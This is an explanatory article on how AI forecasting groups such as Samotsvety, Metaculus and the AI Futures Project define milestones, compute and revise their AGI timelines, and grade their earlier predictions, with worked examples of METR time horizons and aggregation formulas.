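# How AI forecasting groups revise their timelines and grade their own predictions

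## What a timeline revision is and why published dates move

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A revision is a published change to an earlier timeline by the same person, group or crowd. Since about 2020, several groups have published timelines with probabilities, and most have revised their figures more than once.

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong results in forecasting competitions. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions, which anyone can enter, into a crowd forecast. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI's computing power, cost and abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and of people with good forecasting records. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes detailed scenarios of how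 AI might develop. Its best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Several of these groups rely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### What a timeline contains

A usable timeline names a milestone, defines it precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, and spreads probability over the possible dates. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of academic AI researchers that produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but the medians are 69 years apart. The researchers' answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether the question asked for the probability by a given year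 or the year for a given probability.

Most misreadings start with the distribution. An invented forecaster sees ten equally likely outcomes, with the milestone arriving in 2028, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2055 or 2085. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, with 30%. The median is 2030, because half the outcomes have happened by the end of that year. The mean is 2039, because the few very late outcomes raise it. If the last outcome moves from 2085 to 2185, the mean jumps ten years while the mode and the median don't change. If the forecaster allows any chance of "never", there is no finite mean, which is a good reason to publish medians.

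Real timelines have this lopsided shape because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can take many decades. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly the team's mode. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, broadly human-level AI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with the output of a new model and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) called that comparison wrong. Lifland's median was already four years later than 2027, so the same method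 would show a four-year delay for him even if he had not changed his forecast.

Forecasters who use a computer model can run it once with every input at its median value, or thousands of times with inputs drawn at random, and the single run may not match the median of the many runs. An all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after using judgment to adjust the model's output. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation, but he published mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

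### The milestones and their order

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that "timelines" can mean the time until an AI system has some ability, until it changes the physical world, or until human decisions no longer affect the outcome. For this reason, the AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word AGI and uses narrower milestones, all concerning what the leading AI company has internally. The definition of one milestone, the superhuman coder, comes from Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The other definitions come from the team's later work, including the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

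| Milestone | In plain words | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | On 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone matches the human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The AI does any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of the computing power, the company runs 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
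| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | The AI is an AC, and it also equals a staff of top human researchers in "research taste" |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | In almost every kind of mental work, the AI matches or beats the leading human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |

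Research taste means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The rows follow the order in which the team expects the milestones, but only part of that order is true by definition. A SAR must also be an AC, but under the current definitions, an SC's thirtyfold speed need not come before a SAR. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the level beyond TED-AI, and its margin over the best humans is twice the best humans' margin over the median professional. When the team plots a date for "AGI", it means TED-AI. Other groups define AGI differently, often as something weaker.

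### METR's time horizon

The most common measurement in these forecasts is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it lacks reliable times it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

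$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses one half, which is $t = 2^{a/b}$. At 80% the bracket equals ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $2^{(a-1.39)/b}$. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap widens as the curve gets flatter (smaller *b*). In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that its usual curve tends to be too flat. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and up to doubled their 80% horizons.

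A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The figure also applies only to software work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen.

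The doubling time is how long the best systems' horizon takes to double. Analysts plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and read the doubling time off the slope. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful.

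A forecaster can get a date from this by counting doublings. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) takes about 5.6 doublings, or some 20 months if each takes 3.6 months and about 40 if each takes seven. METR's traditional error bar on a single model's horizon, a factor of two either way, is only one doubling, so it moves the date by a few months. The trend is also more robust than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

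The least certain parts of the extrapolation are the future shape of the curve and the horizon at which it should stop. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves that match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. One possibility is superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes faster than the one before. In April 2025 Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each gave that a probability of 40% or more, and modelled it as every doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite series of doublings takes 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The two disagreed about the horizon that an SC would need. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of work and Lifland's was ten years. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that difference alone shifts the forecast by more than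 two years.

### Four reasons for a new date

A published date can move because new evidence about AI has come in, the forecaster has fixed or replaced a model, the definition or conditions have changed, or the forecaster has given weight to someone else's opinion. Only the first of these gives readers new information about AI itself.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines, and named a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic as the biggest single cause. Lifland and colleagues read the report as implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The absence of an event can also be evidence. If 2028 passes without the milestone, the invented forecaster above must remove three of the ten outcomes. The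 median of the remaining seven is 2035, five years later than before, although the forecaster has changed nothing else.

Repairing a model can move a forecast date just as far. When the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, and the group attributed more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence. One programming error in the old model had shifted the date by about nine months. Shifts this large suggest that the data constrain such models only loosely. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that a single setting in the new model, which governs how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

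Changes of definition are easier to miss. The team's headline milestone went from SC to the slightly weaker AC, which brings the date forward even if nobody's beliefs change. The team's definition of SAR once required it to match top researchers who were 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast, and the current version drops that requirement. Older records are less consistent. For example, the team's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a 2020 statement about the "point of no return", which is a different event. In August 2026 the team specified that its dates assume development "as fast as is technically feasible", so a deliberate slowdown would delay the milestone without proving the forecast wrong.

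Careful wording helps, but people can still interpret a forecasting question differently. METR spent considerable effort defining a threefold acceleration of AI progress for a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, yet METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) still found signs that participants had understood it differently. Companies often word their predictions more loosely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what Anthropic meant by "powerful AI" to establish what would make the prediction wrong.

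Deference to other forecasters is the hardest cause of a revision to see from outside, though the AI Futures Project is fairly open about it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up AI gives to coding (strictly, the part above 1x) doubles every five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied about 3.6 months, but he was deferring in part to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Such deference is often sensible, but when forecasters who listen to one another converge on a date, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent forecasters.

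Most revisions have several of these causes. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project attributed the change to results from new models, a switch to METR's revised task suite, a lower estimate of the horizon an AC needs, and some weight on company researchers who expected automation sooner. A published date can also stay the same after its author's estimate changes. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The median had moved later by publication, he said, but changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work.

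Whether a forecaster has changed a prediction therefore doesn't by itself show how well they reasoned. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2001 that there is an even chance of it by 2028. Overreaction, meaning a revision larger than the evidence justifies, shows up only over a series of revisions, if later ones tend to undo earlier ones.

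Some groups also publish self-assessments, in which they grade their own earlier predictions. They can grade only predictions whose outcomes are already known. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened that year, and estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Their dates for TED-AI can't be graded yet, and its arrival will provide only one date to compare with a distribution that spans decades.

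## Samotsvety, 2022 to 2023: a small expert team updates within months

Samotsvety published an AGI forecast in September 2022 and revised it four and a half months later, in January 2023. The team began when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland entered a forecasting competition together on CSET-Foretell, a platform now called INFER. They won its first two seasons by wide margins. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and what happened, so lower is better. In 2021 the team's relative Brier score was −3.259 and the second-best team's was −0.889, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. The founders then recruited people with strong records elsewhere, mainly on the public site Good Judgment Open. Twelve members list their scores from that site, which range from 63% to 82% of the median.

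### Lifland's revision after MATH and MMLU

The members did much worse when they forecast AI benchmarks. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on the platform Hypermind that offered prize money for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022 and three later dates. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects.

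*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the crowd's forecasts with the results after the first deadline passed. The crowd had expected 12.7% on MATH, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU it had expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the crowd's distribution. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition test, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate interference. The size of the MATH miss was partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline.

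Lifland's own MATH forecast was further off than the crowd's. He had complained that Hypermind's interface kept him from entering wide enough distributions, but he thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the interface can't explain the error in that forecast, because the team used a tool that accepted any distribution. The June 2022 score was already at about the forecast's 75th percentile, which means the team had given only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

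Lifland reported in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022* (2022) that he now expected transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, sooner than he had before. He had raised his probability of it arriving by 2036 from just over 10% to about 20%, and moved his median date from about 2060 to about 2050. He had also moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033.

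He attributed the misses to underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and to ignoring how quickly AI systems tend to master new language benchmarks. They passed human performance on SuperGLUE, an earlier benchmark, in about a year and a half. His Metaculus record suggested a more general problem, because outcomes on questions with numerical answers landed in the extreme tails of his distributions too often.

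Scored errors drove this revision but didn't determine its size. Lifland adjusted intuitively for how surprised he was, a method he called "very brittle", and said he had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked. His other two reasons for the new median were that he had reconsidered his hesitations about short timelines and had been reading Daniel Kokotajlo. A commenter argued that the forecasts had all erred in the same direction, so human-level AI should also come sooner than expected. Lifland replied that a few benchmarks were weak evidence, and that an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had leaned slightly the other way.

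Steinhardt revised at least his math olympiad forecast too little. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, eight years before even his revised median. Scoring past errors seems to help forecasters most when they next forecast the same questions. Steinhardt forecast MATH and MMLU again for mid-2023, and *Language models surprised us* reports that the outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts.

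### The September 2022 forecasts

That September, Lifland published *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, to which eleven members contributed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had asked for the numbers after Lifland mentioned, in a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that his teammates took the risk from AI more seriously than he expected. The forecasts also answered three questions from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November.

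| Question | Aggregate of all 11 | Aggregate of the 5 outside effective altruism | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before sufficiently advanced AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
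| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The FTX Foundation defined AGI as AI that transforms the world, economically or otherwise, about as much as cheap AI that could replace all human labour would.

To combine the answers, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds. A probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$, so for the remaining $n$ forecasters

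$$O = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

Two forecasters at 10% and 70%, for example, combine to 34%, while their simple average is 40%.

The smaller group in the table is five people who weren't highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety. Lifland reported their forecasts separately because effective altruists pay unusual attention to AI risk and might have skewed the result. The five gave much lower probabilities of disaster but roughly the same dates, so involvement in effective altruism doesn't seem to explain the team's timelines. The sample is tiny, though, and the five may still have had an unusual interest in AI.

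Lifland said the members hadn't had time to write down their reasons. About five of them had some expertise in AI, and most had at least read a long report on AI takeover by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Lifland ranked the team's aggregate below the individual forecasts of people like Carlsmith, who had spent far longer on the subject. He ranked it above an aggregate of superforecasters, people with top results in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, but admitted to bias on that comparison.

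### The January 2023 revision

Epoch AI then asked for an updated estimate for its literature review on timelines. The team met on 21 January 2023 and published three days later. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) lists eight individual forecasts, identified only by number.

Under a new definition, AGI would arrive when someone developed a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges do their best to identify the AI and the human participants do their best to prove they are human. The AI would pass if at least half the judges found it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Those participants would be in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and could consult experts. The organisers told forecasters to apply the definition "in spirit" and not to worry about odd edge cases.

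The average probabilities were 31% by 2030 (individual answers ranged from 20% to 40%), 63% by 2050 (44% to 75%) and 81% by 2100 (67% to 93%). The published median date of 2041 is the mean of eight personal medians. Six of these fall between 2034 and 2039, and the other two, 2050 and 2060, raise the mean. The published date for 90% probability, 2164, excludes two forecasters whose probability never reached 90% because they thought some other catastrophe might come first.

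| | September 2022 | January 2023 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 11 | 8 | Mostly the same people |
| Meaning of AGI | Transforms the economy or the world | Passes a hard Turing test | No |
| By 2030 | Not asked | 31% | No earlier figure |
| By late 2042 | 32% | About 50%, judging from the 2041 median | Only loosely |
| By 2050 | Not asked | 63% | No earlier figure |
| By 2100 | 73% | 81% | Only loosely |

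September's 81% for transformative AI by 2100 happens to match January's 81% for AGI, but only the September forecast was conditional on no catastrophe coming first.

Yagudin and colleagues described the old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100, but the 20-year forecast rose from 32% to about 50%, which roughly doubles the odds. The lowest forecast moved even more. In September it was 10% within 20 years, and in January it was already 20% by 2030. The forecaster who gave 10% may have changed their mind a lot, skipped the second round or responded to the new definition. The figures are anonymous, so there is no way to tell which from them.

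The method of aggregation explains little of the change. The September formula gives 30%, 64% and 82% for the January answers. A bigger change in method does make a difference. David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch's review, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each forecaster's answers before combining them. He got 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050, 89% by 2100 and a median of 2043. His 2100 figure is eight points above the published one, a gap as large as the whole revision since September. This is probably because a gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so it assigns no probability to "never".

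The change of definition is harder to dismiss, because switching from an economic definition to a test could have produced much of Samotsvety's revision. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a median date of 2060 for a system that passed four tests, one of them a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In a survey after the tournament, which used almost the same economic definition as the FTX Foundation's, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey was unpaid and involved no discussion, which may account for part of the gap.

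### Was it ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the two forecasts, but Yagudin and colleagues never mentioned it. They gave three reasons for the revision.

The first reason was that members had had more time to think, including about whether they had mainly heard arguments from one side. The second was a change of method. Some members still gave weight to sceptical estimates based on how long people have tried to build AGI without succeeding, but the team as a whole had moved towards imagining progress year by year and asking what might slow it, such as a war over Taiwan. The third was new evidence. Members had spent a lot of time using the latest systems, had seen other people build impressive applications on them, and had read that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

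The change of method could have raised the numbers by itself. The simplest of the sceptical estimates is Laplace's law. After $n$ years of failure, it puts the chance of success within the next $m$ years at

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If the attempt began in 1956, when AI research got its name, there had been 66 years of failure by the end of 2022. The formula then gives 11% by 2030 and 23% within 20 years. Both are well below the team's January figures, so giving the formula less weight moves a forecast earlier.

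ChatGPT was very probably among the systems that members had tried, so it may well have contributed to the revision. But it was at most part of one of the three reasons the forecasters gave, and they didn't say how much each reason counted. The revision therefore isn't a clear example of forecasters reacting, or overreacting, to a famous release.

### Objections and caveats

Most of the criticism in the comments concerned the Turing test. A reader posting as aogara argued that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI that fooled them might have little economic effect if it was expensive or if regulators held it back. The forecasters had already conceded the first point. The reader suggested forecasting economic growth, the date of human disempowerment or a jump in world energy use instead. Sempere objected that GDP misses a lot of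 value, such as Wikipedia's. Yagudin replied that the definition was meant to be read in spirit, but aogara thought the shared idea of AGI behind that instruction was too vague, since different routes to advanced AI carry different risks.

Another reader, Michael St Jules, asked whether the team was also making one-year AI forecasts, which would help others decide how far to trust the long ones. Yagudin had written down some loose expectations about the next generation of language models and encouraged teammates to do the same, but he didn't intend to post his on the forum. So the January forecast came without any short-range AI predictions that outsiders could grade. The team has reviewed its mistakes elsewhere, including in a post-mortem of a US Supreme Court forecast in which it gave 81% to the wrong outcome.

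Samotsvety raised three substantial caveats about its own forecasts. The team's track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. The 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. Members who found AI important might have been more likely to take part. Largely the same people answered both times, so this selection bias affects the level of the forecasts more than the change between them. It may help explain why Samotsvety expected AGI so much sooner than the tournament's superforecasters, whose short-range records were also excellent.

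### An old forecast that stays in use

As of May 2026, Samotsvety's site had no AGI timeline newer than its 2023 forecast, and its latest news post was from October 2024. In that post, Samotsvety (2024) gave a 10% chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next decade. One member put the chance of superintelligence in that period at about 40%, but the team gave no joint date and linked to its 2022 and 2023 forecasts instead. By then some members were busy with other projects. Sempere works with Sentinel, a team that watches for early signs of large catastrophes. Lifland went on to the AI Futures Project, whose *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* promises regular revisions.

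People still cite the January 2023 numbers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a widely read overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quotes Metaculus figures from February 2026 but still lists Samotsvety's forecast as "~28%" by 2030, which matches Atkinson's recalculation rather than the team's own 31%. The overview labels the forecast as dating from 2023 and warns that the team's members have an unusual interest in AI. But its table attributes Metaculus's four-part definition, which includes robotics, to Samotsvety as well, though the team had used only the Turing test. The overview also describes the team's 2023 dates as considerably earlier than its 2022 ones without mentioning that the definition had changed.

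A forecast goes out of date even when it is quoted correctly. On average, the eight forecasters expected the probability of AGI to reach 10% in 2026. If that year ends without AGI, the same beliefs imply about 23% by 2030 instead of 31%, and a median of about 2044 instead of 2041. But news about AI has pushed forecasts the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that expert forecasts had moved from mid-century towards the near term over the past five years. Readers can't tell how Samotsvety's members would weigh the two, so the 2023 figure is evidence of little beyond what they thought in 2023. Leaving it unrevised does make the 31% easy to find at the end of 2030, when it can be graded if people agree on what passing the test "in spirit" means.

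## Metaculus: how a crowd's AGI date moved, and how its AI record was graded

Samotsvety published two AGI forecasts and then stopped. Metaculus recalculates its AGI dates whenever a member enters or withdraws a forecast, so its record contains many small revisions, most with no stated reason. About 1,900 people have forecast on the site's main AGI question since it opened in August 2020, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the question one of the site's most cited.

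### How Metaculus computes the date

On a question about a date, each member enters a probability distribution over the possible dates. Metaculus keeps each member's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from the oldest ($n = 1$) to the newest, and gives them weights

$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

It then combines the weighted distributions into one, the community prediction, and the headline date is its median. Metaculus says it designed the method to respond to big changes of opinion while staying fairly insensitive to outliers.

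The formula favours recent forecasts more than it seems to. If 1,900 forecasts are standing, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight, and the newest 250 carry about 95%. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age in days, so if nobody adds or updates a forecast for a year, the same 60 or so still carry half the weight.

### Two definitions of general AI

Metaculus has two main AGI questions with different criteria. Anthony (2020) posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), opened on 23 August.

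| | Weakly general AI (question 3479) | General AI (question 5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person can easily do every task | At least some people can do every task |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | Average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects |
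| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section from images of the pages, having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training | Solve coding problems, with only the first answer counting |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware |

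A single system has to meet all the criteria of a Metaculus question. Under Metaculus's test for this, which Matuschak quotes, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a problem, for example, or describe its progress while it builds the model car. Both Metaculus questions ask when such a system will be publicly announced, which could be well after a company has it.

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) drew attention to the dates, and one commenter objected that the criteria are technical benchmarks of little importance in themselves. Readers care about AI that could automate all labour or scientific research, and the questions rest on the assumption that an AI that meets the benchmarks could do this too. Samotsvety's Turing test had drawn a similar objection. The robotics criterion adds another mismatch, because it requires building a model Ferrari,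 and an AI might do most office work for years before it could do that.

The criteria for general AI in the February 2026 version recorded by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* also can't all be original, because they include MMLU, which was first published in September 2020, after the question had opened. The earliest medians may therefore refer to a somewhat different milestone.

### The medians since 2020

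| Time of reading | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Not yet open | About 2050 |
| August 2020 | About 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | About 2047 | – |
| About early 2022 | – | October 2042 |
| July 2022 | June 2036 | – |
| September 2022 | July 2043 | – |
| March 2023 | About 2033 | About mid-2025 |
| January to February 2025 | April 2030 | December 2026 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
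| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2028 |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |
| Between 10 November and early December 2026 | April 2030 | – |

The two oldest figures for weakly general AI come from The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median at the time was January 2026. Leong recorded the levels as of 24 March 2023.

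The Metaculus crowd's date for general AI was 2033 in both March 2023 and June 2026. It moved to 2030 and back in between, and was at 2030 again by the end of 2026. Most of these moves look small beside the crowd's uncertainty. At the end of October 2025, the middle half of its distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045, almost 17 years. The crowd became more confident during 2026, as the range narrowed to about 12 years around June and eight and a half a few months later.

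### Do the turns match the releases?

Some changes in these medians match the timing of big AI releases well, but several apparent matches turn out to be weak when checked closely, so charting the two together can't reliably show the releases' effects.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, before the general AI question existed, so forecasts on that question can't show how the crowd reacted to the release. The August 2020 low of about 2032 comes from the question's first nine days, when few people could have made forecasts. Earlier that year, the crowd had put the *easier* milestone at about 2050. GPT-3 may explain some of that 18-year gap, but the small number of early forecasters is at least as good an explanation.

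The rise to 2047 by October 2021 is harder to understand. One reader guessed that people were disappointed not to have seen a GPT-4. The writer Gwern Branwen found the pattern puzzling because 2021 was full of research supporting the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more data keep getting more capable, and he thought this research should have moved the date earlier. He also noted that the date seemed to start falling around December 2021. If the fall had begun in February 2022 or later, he could have attributed it to well-known systems such as Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato, all large models from Google or DeepMind, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2.

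Others replied that the data were too noisy to date the turn to a month. Some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than any made at the end of 2021, and fitting a line with a kink will always produce a date for the kink. Another suggested cause was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The technique was starting to attract attention at about that time, but this is the sort of explanation people find only once they know which month they need to explain.

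The best match is April 2022. Google published PaLM on April 4, and by April 18 the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was mocking Metaculus for moving its date about five years earlier in response to evidence that he said hadn't changed his view at all. He later counted further moves in that direction as a success for his own foresight. A Metaculus member replied that anyone could have foreseen them. The member gave an 80% chance that the general AI median would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later at some point in the same period. Both soon happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time after that.

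That summer's swing makes the effect of ChatGPT very hard to measure, because its size depends mostly on the starting month. The median fell by ten years from September 2022 to March 2023, a period in which both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but by only three years if measured from July 2022. Both starting months are legitimate, and no release on the scale of ChatGPT explains the seven-year rise between them. ChatGPT probably did move the crowd, since the median did not return to the 2040s in any later reading.

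Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 the following January. The February 2025 median of April 2030 is consistent with forecasters being impressed by them, but the previous reading in the table is almost two years older, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. By the end of October 2025 the median had increased by more than three years, while reasoning models kept improving. Some disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, may have contributed. The easier question modestly supports this explanation, because its median barely changed between Metaculus's July and August readings (2 May and 19 April 2027), then increased by six months by the end of October.

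In 2026 the general AI date stayed in early 2033 until about June and then fell by more than two years within a few months. Metaculus members can list "key factors" on a question, and by late 2026 those on *When will the first general AI system be devised* included the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November. That update can't have caused the main fall, because the median had already reached November 2030 by October at the latest. At most it contributed to a final shift of seven months in the date, and if so, part of the crowd was following another forecaster rather than assessing AI directly.

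The key factors are otherwise a poor guide to the crowd's reasoning. Longterm Wiki's version lists a Chinese war with Taiwan, the entry with the most votes, as making AGI arrive earlier, and reliable long-running AI agents as making it arrive later. Either the labels are reversed or many members misread them.

### How the median moves without news about AI

Metaculus gives an example of how a crowd's median can change with who is forecasting. Alex gives an event an 80% chance, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median drops to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything.

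The effect is harder to see with hundreds of members, but the weights still make it large. About 1,500 people had forecast on general AI by February 2025, and about 1,800 by the end of October. If none of the original 1,500 had updated since February, the 300 newcomers would have held about 98% of the weight. Many of the old members surely did update, so the true share was lower. Even so, the crowd that answered 2033 may have been largely different people from the crowd that answered 2030. Big news can have the same effect if it attracts people who are more excited about AI, or more sceptical of it, than the existing members. The median then moves in the week of a release even if nobody revises a forecast.

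Members can also "reaffirm" a forecast, which records it again with a new date. Their forecast then counts as the most recent, so a member who still holds a view from 2022 can go from almost no weight to the maximum with one click.

Old forecasts can also distort the crowd's distribution by leaving probability on dates that have passed. Someone who entered a forecast in 2022 and never updated it still has probability on 2023, 2024 and 2025. At one time the crowd's distribution implied a 4% chance that AGI already existed, although the question was still open. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily keeps this error small as long as enough people update.

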